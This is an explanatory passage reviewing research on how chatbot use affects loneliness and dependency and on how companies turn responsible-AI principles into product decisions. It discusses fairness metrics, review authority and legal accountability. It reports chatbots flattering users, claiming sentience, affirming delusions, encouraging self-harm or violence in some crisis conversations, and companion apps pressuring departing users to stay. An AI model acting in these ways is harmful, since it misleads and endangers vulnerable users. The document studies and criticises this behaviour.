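Over the month, 23% of participants came to like the model less but grew sadder at parting from it. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows it for every 23 who use a warm model instead of a cold one. The pattern is well short of addiction, in which people carry on despite harm to their health or livelihood. Since the trial found no such harm on average, the researchers think the bigger risk is that AI use crowds out healthier activities.

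*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, this one of ChatGPT. The research team, which included OpenAI staff, asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

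These choices had very small effects. After adjusting for time spent, people who used the neutral and engaging voices scored 0.04 and 0.03 lower on loneliness, respectively, than those who used text, on a scale of 1 to 4. They also scored 0.07 and 0.11 lower on emotional dependence, on a scale of 1 to 5, so the engaging voice did not make people more dependent than text, though it might seem the riskiest design. Personal conversations raised loneliness by 0.03 compared with open-ended ones but lowered dependence by 0.06.

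The trial's better-known result is that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But the researchers did not assign how long people talked, so this is a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonely, or people who are becoming lonely may talk to a chatbot more. The team adjusted for loneliness at the start, but this can't rule out the second explanation, because someone might become lonelier during the month after losing a friend. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT helps, since everyone used it and the season or holidays could explain the change.

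Taking AI away is a more direct way to find out what using it does. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person and felt better supported. Mood, broader wellbeing and time spent working didn't clearly change.

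84% of participants said they mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, and only 3% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some people in the two-week group said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. So an assistant that completes every task well can still remove some small reasons to talk to people.

The effect is small, and participants knew their group, which could have influenced how they described their social lives. Two weeks after the break, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people answered that survey. Everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who would refuse that offer may depend on AI more.

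### Companions, disclosure and loneliness

Much of the evidence on companion apps comes from surveys. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.ai. Those who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored 0.48 lower on the study's wellbeing measure than similar users who gave a different main reason.

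The gap was wider among people who disclosed more about themselves. Stanford University calls this striking because disclosure tends to help in human relationships. However, the result depends on how the researchers identify companionship users. It appears when they count only people who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, who made up just 11.8% of the sample, or about 133 people. When they counted everyone who described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "partner", 51% were companionship users, and the link with disclosure was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Among people with other main reasons, those who disclosed more had slightly higher wellbeing.

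The university's account also says that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks, but the study's own model suggests a more complicated pattern. Intense use overall went with higher wellbeing, and this link was stronger for people with smaller networks. Using chatbots for companionship went with lower wellbeing, and the researchers found no sign that it made up for having few friends.

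A single survey can't show whether companions make people unhappy or unhappy people seek companions, though following people over time helps a little. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.ai users, and 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Those whose social use of chatbots remained high had lower wellbeing, and the statistical model links this to spending less time with people in person. But the second survey measured both chatbot use and time with people, so it can't show which changed first. Someone might have turned to a chatbot after their friends moved away. Nearly two thirds of the original participants also dropped out, and the indirect links between chatbot use and wellbeing were tiny, at about −0.02.

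*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a separate year-long study of adults in four countries. The study suggests that loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this may then have made them lonelier.

Other studies find benefits. *Living with AI Companions* cites several in which companions reduced loneliness or helped people feel heard, including work by De Freitas, whose team also documented the apps' manipulative messages to users saying goodbye. An app can comfort someone and still pressure them to stay. In a randomised trial of American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, people who used a therapy chatbot improved significantly more than people on a waiting list. That chatbot was designed to treat those conditions, so the result may not carry over to a general assistant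 or a romantic character.

The choice of comparison also matters. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 new university students spent two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI companion or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the companion did no better than the journal. In a before-and-after study of the companion alone, researchers could have mistaken any improvement that came from settling in at university for an effect of the companion.

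### Conversations that feed delusions

Averages can also hide rare and severe harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown signs of delusional thinking in long exchanges with chatbots, such as believing they had discovered faster-than-light travel. Many of them came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. Where the chatbot model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed with the researchers' labels about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

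The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%. The paper reports sycophancy in over 70% of chatbot messages in one place and over 80% in another. Both figures need careful interpretation because the team's definition includes summarising what the user said to show understanding, which ordinary helpful chatbots also do.

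The chatbots' responses to people in crisis are more worrying. After 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The paper gives the rate of encouraging violence as a third in most places, but one passage gives 17%, perhaps confusing it with the rate of discouraging violence.

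After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages. A company that rewarded long conversations could therefore end up rewarding romance. But the romance may not have prolonged the conversations, since people who are already absorbed may both write romantic messages and keep talking.

Everyone in the study reported harm, so the study can't show how common such cases are. It also has no comparison group of similar people who never used a chatbot, and some participants might have developed delusions anyway. The logs do show that chatbots repeatedly agreed with delusional claims when a sensible friend would have expressed doubt.

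*DelusionEval* (2026) found that newer models still behaved in ways characteristic of delusional spirals. The researchers cut conversations from 18 people who had experienced such spirals into 677 test histories, gave these to more recent models, and compared the replies with what the original chatbot had written. The test is demanding because each history already contains the earlier chatbot's encouragement, so a model that fails to break out of a spiral might still have avoided starting one.

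### What companies do, and whether it works

Since August 2025, ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions. That month OpenAI also described changes that would make ChatGPT more empathic, have it refer people in distress to resources such as crisis lines, and send conversations to human reviewers when a user seems likely to hurt someone. Anthropic has added restrictions to Claude to address mental health problems. Character.ai announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. OpenAI and Anthropic have also estimated how many conversations involve emotional needs or mental health problems.

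There is little independent evidence that these measures work. None of the trials described above tested a break reminder, a distress detector or an age limit. Moore and colleagues' logs include too few conversations with GPT-5 to compare it with GPT-4o, though those conversations still showed sycophancy and delusional content. *DelusionEval* tests the models' replies without the reminders and human reviewers used in finished products.

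Each of these safeguards could fail. People can easily dismiss a break reminder. An age limit protects only the teenagers the company correctly identifies, and some of them may move to a less careful app. Distress detection may work at the start of a conversation but fail hundreds of messages later. It needs to work late in long conversations because romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in the longer conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs.

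Companies could test most of these measures with methods they already use. To test break reminders, for example, OpenAI could show them to a random half of consenting users and survey both groups a month later on sleep, loneliness and time with friends. Shorter sessions alone would not show that users benefited. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm with researchers and to publish the results of safety experiments whatever the outcome. Otherwise, a company can publicise only the safeguards that worked.

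### The objection that this is paternalistic

Adults are entitled to enjoy things that don't improve their wellbeing scores, and many would resent a chatbot that decided they had talked enough. A company also knows little about any one user's life. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that a single default can't suit everyone and promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

This objection has little force against reducing sycophancy. Users can ignore a candid answer, and people who want an outside view of a quarrel don't get one from a chatbot that always takes their side. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering answers without recognising the bias, so their ratings don't show that they would have chosen to be flattered. Companies can't stay neutral, because they choose how much weight to give users' approval when they train a model, and a high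 weight favours what people want in the moment over what they may want later.

Users can also set the standard themselves. An app could ask people how much they want to use it, then remind them of their limit. Some people might choose a lower limit after trying a break. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had gone without AI for two weeks reported using it less two weeks later, when they were free to use it, and felt more in control of their lives. Persona settings also give users a choice, but they have effects that users may not expect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a warmer model made people more likely to see it as a friend and to believe that AI is conscious.

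The objection is strongest against restrictions on adults who are not in crisis. A widower might talk to a companion chatbot every evening and say that it helps. Surveys link companionship use to lower wellbeing, but they can't show that he would be happier without it, and the trials found average effects close to zero. A company that cut him off for his own good would be relying on weak evidence. It would have a stronger case for intervening if he began to believe that the chatbot was his late wife. The objection is that companies should respect his judgement, and the chatbot's agreement could then be damaging that judgement.

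## How companies turn principles into product decisions

A company that promises to treat people fairly keeps or breaks that promise in everyday decisions about data, tests and release dates. Responsible AI work is what a company does to try to make its AI fair, safe, transparent and accountable. Fairness is the easiest of these aims to trace through a company, because a team that tests for it has to define it in numbers. Researchers have also been studying such teams for years. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) drew on interviews with 35 people at ten major companies and a survey of 267 more, and seems to have been the first to examine these teams' problems systematically.

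### A fairness principle on its way to launch

Imagine a company whose software reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. The company's published principles include fairness, which might pass through six stages:

1. Executives adopt a policy that commits every product to fairness.
2. The product team fills in a checklist about who could lose out and what data the software learns from.
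3. Colleagues from other departments question the plan at a design review, while it is still cheap to change.
4. Data scientists compare the software's results for different groups of applicants.
5. Someone with authority looks at the results and approves, delays or cancels the launch.
6. After the launch, the team monitors complaints and results, and corrects the software if necessary.

A team can take fairness through the first three stages without defining it. At the fourth, the team has to choose which groups to compare, which metric to use and how large a difference to accept. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) discusses the trade-offs in designing this kind of test, which reports performance separately for each group. The results below are invented.

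| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants recommended | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified applicants recommended | 50 | 70 |
| Share of all applicants recommended | 45% | 31% |
| Share of qualified applicants recommended | 80% | 80% |
| Share of recommended applicants who are qualified | 89% | 77% |
| Share of all applicants judged correctly | 85% | 87% |

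The software recommends far fewer people from group B, but a qualified applicant has the same chance of being recommended in either group. Its recommendations from group B are less reliable, although its overall accuracy is slightly higher for that group.

Better engineering can't make the groups match on all of the first three percentages. In group A, the software recommends 45% of applicants and 89% of those are qualified, so 40% of applicants are both recommended and qualified. Starting instead from the 50% who are qualified, of whom the software recommends 80%, gives the same 40%. Groups that matched on all three percentages would therefore have to contain the same share of qualified people, and these groups don't. The word "fairness" in the policy doesn't specify which kind of equality matters most, so the team has to decide.

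The team then decides how large a difference is acceptable. Group B's selection rate is 69% of group A's. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment regulation, anything below 80% is a warning sign of discrimination. The rule is convenient for programmers because it is a single number. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) criticises popular fairness toolkits for including the rule without its legal nuances. A pass from such a toolkit therefore doesn't establish that a system complies with the law.

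The choice of groups can also hide a problem. Suppose that 60 of group B's 300 qualified applicants are over 50, and the software recommends 36 of them, or 60%. It recommends 85% of the other 240, but the table shows only the overall figure of 80%. With only 60 people, the 60% estimate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and smaller subgroups would give even less reliable figures. The company may not know applicants' ages or ethnicity, since many companies restrict the collection of demographic data.

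Even the category "qualified" is questionable, because an employer usually learns how well someone does a job only after hiring them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that when selection has shaped the data, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the team makes explicit assumptions about that selection. It also shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data are representative but reflect real disparities.

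Many teams never reach these difficulties. In the interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), only a few people reported using explicit fairness metrics. The rest were split almost evenly between those with few or no metrics and those who used ordinary performance measures instead. In the invented case, that measure would be overall accuracy, which makes the software look slightly better for the group it recommends less often.

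### Who can delay a launch

Data scientists who report the 69% and recommend a delay have a strong case if the company set a minimum of 80% before the test. Without a minimum set in advance, a manager with a release date to meet can decide that 69% is close enough.

Some companies set risk thresholds that a product must meet before release, and some have created oversight boards. Deng, Balayn and colleagues' *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), the largest review of this research discussed here, finds that formal review boards are fairly rare. Those that exist often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. Staff frequently meet resistance from leaders when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, few companies with published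 principles define who is responsible for applying them in daily work.

There seem to be no good figures on who can stop a launch. The closest come from *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025), which surveyed 130 practitioners on who decides which colleagues and outsiders to involve in a project. Of these, 44% named developers among the main decision-makers, 35% named top executives and 35% named the legal team. Only 14% named an ethics owner and 9% a user experience (UX) researcher. Someone who can't decide whom to consult is unlikely to be able to veto a release, although the survey didn't cover vetoes.

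OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease, which shows what can happen without a clear veto. The company later promised to let behavioural problems block a release, a change in authority as well as in testing.

### What has changed since 2023

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested a product for fairness. Others did so only after a public incident or because one colleague cared about fairness. Some discovered biases "by happenstance", and one organisation told its staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities".

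Since 2023, more practitioners have described established test procedures and jobs devoted to responsible AI. More also use toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, which many had not heard of before 2022. Teams adapt checklists to their own work, and some collect users' reports of failures in internal databases. In a few companies, good documentation counts towards employees' performance targets.

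There is fairly good evidence that practitioners have become more aware of AI ethics. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Most other comparisons over time involve different people and questions, so some of the apparent progress could come from changes in who took part.

Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The problem persists in recent studies. By the review's counts, 54 studies appeared before 2023 and 107 in 2023 or later, so even if all 54 earlier studies reported the problem, at least 67 of the later ones must have too. Companies have evidently added roles and tools without giving the work equal priority.

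These counts don't show how many companies have the problem. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies, while only three studies observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and may be more frustrated. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), which is based on interviews with technical staff at seven large technology companies, claims only that the challenges it describes exist, not that they are common.

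The participants are also mostly Western. Only nine of the studies included anyone from Asia. The review gives the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another, so the exact balance is unclear. Few of the studies deal specifically with generative AI, so the findings may not describe how today's leading chatbots reach the public. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

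Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes some of the tools they discuss. All nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. There is no obvious sign that these connections softened their main findings, which are unflattering to companies, but reviewers from outside the field might have been more sceptical of the reported progress.

### Deadlines, skills and vague advice

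Responsible AI staff often have to fit their tests into a schedule that the model or product team has already set. In the invented company, they might have time to compare two large groups but not to look at older applicants separately. Participants in several studies described such superficial tests and said they could have done better with more time. Engineers who could help are usually busy with the product. Some people avoid responsible AI work because it can lead to burnout. Start-ups have even less room for this work because they are struggling to survive.

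A small study published after the review's cut-off had a similar finding. The nine practitioners Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* described pressure to put speed and efficiency before ethical reflection.

Lack of knowledge is as common a theme as lack of priority, and each appears in more than 120 of the studies. Some practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting applicants' or customers' sex from the data. This often fails because other details, such as a career break or membership of a women's sports club, can reveal it. Others ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. With the invented hiring data, someone doing this could report only the two equal 80% figures.

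More than 100 studies describe guidance that is too abstract to apply. In one, a 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe, organisations still struggled to apply large technology companies' guidelines, largely because the guidelines did not match particular stages of development.

For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 designers, UX researchers and product managers who had used Google's People + AI Guidebook. The interviewees came from 23 teams, 11 of which had written their own design resources, often with examples from their industry. Several participants struggled to reduce bias in their products, and Yildirim and colleagues consider the industry's advice on fairness too general and underdeveloped. A guideline such as "mitigate social biases" doesn't specify which biases a team should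 look for or how to find them.

The guidebook was still useful, sometimes in ways its makers hadn't planned. People taught themselves and their colleagues from it, and used its vocabulary to talk to engineers. They also cited it in arguments, since a recommendation backed by a published guideline sounded less like personal taste. When one UX researcher wanted to add explanations to a product, the team's only objection was "Should this be part of the MVP" (the minimum viable product, or simplest version worth releasing). The designers persuaded the team by mocking up a few explanations and testing them with users.

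This sample is favourable because everyone in it had chosen to use the guidebook. More than half of them worked at Google, which also funded the study, and Google's legal department took part in approving the paper. The study predates most of today's AI assistants, so it is best read as a historical account, but it remains one of the few detailed accounts of what happens to a guideline after publication.

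### Why designers and engineers can't work separately

In ordinary software development, designers find out what users need and specify how the product should behave, and engineers then build it. Neither group has to know much about the other's work. In *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) argue that AI breaks this division of labour. They examined 280 design guidelines from industry and found that the advice covered the model and its training data as well as the interface.

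In their example, a designer can specify an ordinary to-do list without knowing how the code works. But if the list creates tasks automatically from emails, someone has to decide which emails are typical, what counts as a task, when the software should act alone and how it should handle mistakes. Those decisions require knowledge of both people and models. So does defining "qualified" in the hiring software, a dataset label that determines who gets an interview.

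Subramonyam and colleagues also interviewed 21 professionals at 14 organisations. The successful teams used improvised materials, which the paper calls "leaky abstractions", to share technical details that the usual division of labour would hide. In the invented company, an engineer might show designers a batch of wrongly rejected applications instead of just an accuracy score. Successful teams also delayed committing to a solution. These interviews, too, predate the current generation of AI products, but the problem has probably grown, because many teams now build on another company's model and can't inspect its training data.

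Even in the guidebook study, most participants worked with models that already existed. Of the 20 who were not in lead roles, only three had helped to collect the initial training data. Similarly, Deng and colleagues describe how a company testing a model for bias may not have the personal data it needs, because a separate company built the application and holds the data.

### Users arrive late, and other affected people hardly at all

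Most people in the guidebook study learned about serious problems during testing or after launch, when changes were expensive. One data science team had worked on predicting when a search had found all the relevant results and could stop. User research then showed that people cared only about the first three results, so a conversation at the start could have spared the team this work.

Kallina and colleagues measured how far companies' practice falls short of the public guidance on involving people. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveyed the 130 practitioners about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involvement partly to shift decision-making power towards the people AI affects. Only 11% of the practitioners gave this kind of reason. Many more wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) or make the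 product easier to use (48%).

| Group | Practitioners whose system affects it | Practitioners who involved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

By contrast, 58% involved typical users. The users of hiring software are recruiters, so a team could consult its users thoroughly and never speak to a job applicant. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not clearly more likely to involve that group, but the survey had so few cases of involvement that it could have missed a modest difference.

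Outsiders mostly tested prototypes (42%) or usability (41%), by which point it is too late to change a product's purpose. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its users or other people it would affect. Managers or the customer's managers had usually decided it beforehand.

Most of the survey's participants came from a paid online panel, and the sample was largely male and British. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people interested in the subject. Involvement across the industry may well be lower than in this sample.

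### Four explanations, and what each predicts

The gap between principles and practice has several explanations, which call for different remedies. *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice* lists five obstacles: abstract guidelines, conflicting values, poor measures of success, a fragmented development process, and a lack of internal advocacy and accountability. Most accounts emphasise commercial incentives, missing skills, vague principles or weak authority.

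If commercial incentives are the main cause, we would expect companies to follow a principle when neglecting it would cost them money. Much of the evidence fits this. Practitioners in four surveys ranked privacy, which strong laws protect, as most important. Work on explanations gained support in some companies once customers asked for it. One of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees, who had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, said management would act only "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers". Incentives don't explain why a team that wants to test for fairness uses the wrong metric, though they may explain why the company didn't pay to train the team.

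The skills explanation easily accounts for such mistakes. If it is right, training and better tools should bring practice closer to principle, and the spread of fairness testing since 2023 is consistent with that. But even an expert needs time to run a test and someone willing to act on the result. Only two of the 161 studies are controlled experiments, so there is little direct evidence of how much training achieves on its own.

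Precise principles should cause less trouble than vague ones, but precision doesn't ensure that products meet them. One participant in the guidebook study wanted more precision, asking what was "good enough" for launch. Microsoft's 18 guidelines were specific enough to check, yet products in 2019 still often broke the ones on explanation and user control. A company can also keep a principle vague on purpose, because violations of a precise one are easier to see.

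If weak authority is to blame, products should often launch unchanged after staff find a problem. Nearly half of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees said that the main difficulty was getting colleagues or managers to act on what they had learned from stakeholders. This explanation overlaps with the commercial one, since executives may withhold authority to protect revenue. To separate the two, researchers could study companies where a responsible AI team has a real veto. If the team blocks products that fail its tests, lack of authority was the problem, but if it rarely dares to use its veto when a lot of money is at stake, incentives are the deeper cause.

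On the current evidence, incentives and authority best explain why companies leave known problems unfixed, while missing skills and vague principles better explain why tests are poor or absent. Companies have mainly tackled the missing skills and vague principles, with toolkits, training and guidelines. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, likewise finds that narrow technical remedies do not match barriers that run through whole organisations. Some critics suspect ethics washing, in which companies use ethical commitments to improve their reputation without changing their priorities, but honest teams without time or power could produce the same results.

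### Whether "gap" is the right picture

All four explanations assume that people know what a principle requires, or would know if someone explained it clearly, but that something stops them from doing it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) reject this assumption in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*. They argue that people work out what a principle means while they build things, and that their profession and institution shape which problems they recognise as ethical. Choices that seem technical, such as which data can represent "qualified", are part of this process.

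Most earlier research took place in technology companies, where the profit motive can explain almost any failure. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore chose the fight against human trafficking, where nearly everyone shares a moral purpose. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems in this field, including investigators, researchers, businesspeople and supporters of survivors. They identify four points at which an ethical concern can disappear:

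- Nobody perceives it. One interviewee described searching for traffickers by linking visa, travel and financial records. Asked whether this could lead to racial profiling, the interviewee replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry".
- People perceive it but judge something else more important. An interviewee who sells technology to businesses said that "we still need to drive revenue first".
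- They think it matters but can't act, or leave it to others. A researcher wanted to spend time with the people who would use a risk tool, but had neither the money nor the mandate. A developer argued that ethics was the responsibility of whoever applied the technology.
- They act, but the result is partial or doesn't last. Another interviewee designed a model that took a broader view of who is vulnerable, but few people used it.

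The best evidence for their argument is a disagreement about data. One interviewee's organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation. The organisation assumes that a user might have "an abuser looking over their shoulder", so the chatbot has no accounts, resets after two hours of inactivity and includes a quick-exit button. An investigator who gathers intelligence online wants as many digital traces as possible, and said that people involved in exploitation "have no right to privacy". Both want to stop trafficking, but the organisation sees digital traces as a danger to victims, while the investigator sees them as a way to find victims. Neither a clearer privacy principle nor more training in how to apply it would settle this disagreement.

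Another team decided not to collect photographs of workers, even though frontline staff were in favour, because the risk of harm was too great. Someone who inspected only the finished tool would miss that decision. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore want teams to record which options they rejected and why. They also call for lasting ways for affected people to influence a design, since few interviewees described any direct contact with survivors.

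The argument is persuasive, but it replaces less of the earlier explanations than the title suggests. The person who put revenue first fits the commercial explanation, and the researcher without a mandate fits the one about authority. Only the failure to perceive a problem is a new explanation, and its clearest example is one short interview answer that might reflect caution instead. The evidence also consists only of people's own accounts of their work, and none of the participants were survivors.

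Other research gives the idea some support. In one survey that Deng and colleagues review, the American public cared more about transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did. Practitioners in Europe often said they knew about privacy because of EU data protection law. So a law may change what engineers notice, as well as making violations expensive.

Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, object to the word "gap" because it encourages people to build bridges in the form of toolkits and frameworks, and the field has produced a great many of these while the problem persists. The word is still useful as a description, though. If a company promises fair treatment and its software rejects qualified older applicants more often than qualified younger ones, the older applicants can point to the gap between the promise and the result without knowing what caused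 it.

The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* treats some narrowing as inevitable when people act on a principle, and focuses on how reversible it is and how well it responds to outside complaints. A hiring team that defines fairness as equal chances for qualified applicants has narrowed it to one metric. That may be defensible if rejected applicants can challenge the choice and someone can change it.

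Researchers could test the institutional explanation by showing the plan for the hiring software to engineers, recruiters, employment lawyers and rejected applicants. Before anyone sees a checklist, they would ask each group what might go wrong. If equally committed people from different professions raise different problems, a company needs a wider mix of people at the design review. The researchers could then form mixed teams and give half the teams the power to postpone the launch. If all the teams notice the age problem but only those with that power get it fixed, reviewers need that power as well as a wider mix of people.

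## When a stated principle binds a company

A design review team can postpone a launch only if the company has given it that power, and the company can take the power back. A principle binds a company more strongly when the company is accountable to someone outside it, meaning that the outsider can demand an explanation of the company's conduct, question that explanation and impose consequences for a breach.

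*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 conceptions of accountability. It also describes a rough consensus that accountability has three phases. The organisation gives an account of what it did, those it answers to question and judge that account, and then they decide on the consequences. In the case of a rejected job applicant, these could include a new assessment, compensation, a penalty for the employer or a change in procedure to prevent a repeat of the mistake.

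A lot of corporate reporting on AI covers only the first phase. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), for example, describes an alliance with 18 universities for testing AI risks. Readers can learn about the alliance from the report, but they can't make Microsoft answer questions about it.

### From aspiration to legal duty

Some of a company's statements about AI commit it to more than others. An aspiration describes what the company hopes for. A public commitment describes what the company will do, precisely enough that its conduct could contradict the statement. A contractual promise is an obligation to a particular customer or partner. A legal duty applies whether or not the company agreed to it.

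| Statement | Who can check it | Who can complain | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aspiration: "AI should serve people" | Hardly anyone, since almost any conduct fits | Anyone, but nobody has to respond | Criticism |
| Public commitment: "outside experts will test our models" | Anyone who can get the evidence | Customers and the press, and regulators if the statement misled people | Lost reputation, sometimes a lawsuit |
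| Contractual promise: "we will not train on your data" | The customer, if the contract gives access to records | The customer | Damages or the end of the contract |
| Legal duty: "tell users that this is AI" | Authorities that can demand documents | Depends on the law: a regulator, a state or the person harmed | Fines, court orders or damages |

Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own MAI models on 14 September 2026 and invited comments for six weeks. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to guide development from 2027. In the draft, Microsoft calls the code "the primary governing document" for training MAI models,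 but the company had not yet used it in training.

For now, the code is an aspiration that Microsoft hasn't started to apply, so a user can't fairly accuse the company of breaking it if a MAI model pretends to be a person today. Once Microsoft trains models on the final version, the accusation will make sense but may still be hard to prove. For example, the draft rejects "excessive" anthropomorphism, and Microsoft would decide how much is excessive.

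Microsoft (2023) made a more specific promise that independent outside experts would test any new, highly capable foundation model it trained itself, before the model's release. Anyone could check whether Microsoft kept this promise if it named the testers and published their findings, but it promised only to share summaries with "key stakeholders".

Outsiders can sometimes check a company's claim because the company publishes the evidence. Microsoft said it had trained its MAI models only on "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data*, the company's technical paper then showed that the data included Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

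Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct has a similar name but is already part of a contract. It applies alongside the company's product terms and sets requirements for customers who use Microsoft's AI services, so a document's title does not reliably show whom it binds.

### The ethics-washing argument

The argument that AI principles encourage ethics washing (commitments made only for reputation) has four premises:

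1. A company gains from looking ethical, because customers, employees and lawmakers treat it better.
2. Publishing principles is cheap, particularly if they are vague enough to fit what the company already does.
3. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the principles have changed anything.
4. A company that ignores its principles seldom pays for it.

A company can therefore benefit from publishing principles without following them, and we should expect some companies to do so, so publishing principles is weak evidence of good conduct. Some critics go further and argue that companies publish principles to persuade lawmakers that regulation is unnecessary. That claim is about motives, so it needs separate evidence, such as lobbying records.

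The argument doesn't show that any particular company is insincere, and its premises hold better for some principles than for others. For example, a promise to let users delete their chats is fairly specific, and outsiders can at least check that the button exists. The third and fourth premises also depend on institutions, which can change.

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt gives a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on bad faith. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt notes that many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, and argues that medicine has four supports that AI development lacks:

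- **A common aim:** Doctors owe a duty to the patient. AI developers have no comparable duty to users, and they work for companies that answer to shareholders.
- **A professional history:** Medicine has long-standing norms of good conduct. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no shared tradition of this kind.
- **Methods for applying principles:** Hospitals have ethics committees, review procedures and a large body of past cases. In AI, such methods were still new and mostly untested.
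- **Accountability:** A doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose their licence. Nobody needs a licence to build a chatbot.

Mittelstadt adds that agreement on words such as "fairness" can hide deep political disagreement. The hypothetical hiring team faced this problem when it had to choose a fairness metric.

The comparison may make medicine look better than it is, since ethics committees and licences haven't prevented serious medical scandals. Two of the four supports have also grown since 2019. Companies now have many more methods for applying principles, though few studies test whether they work, and lawmakers have added legal duties. The lack of a duty to users has changed least. Licensing engineers might strengthen professional norms, but it would do little to stop executives from overruling engineers.

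### How a promise can be used against the company

Defenders of public principles reply that such principles give others a standard to hold the company to later. A company that promises nothing is harder to accuse of hypocrisy, and staff can cite a published principle when they argue for a delay. This argument is strongest where a court can also use the principle.

In the United States, a stated principle can bind a company through consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them. State laws are broadly similar, and most also prohibit unfair practices. The FTC's law defines a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

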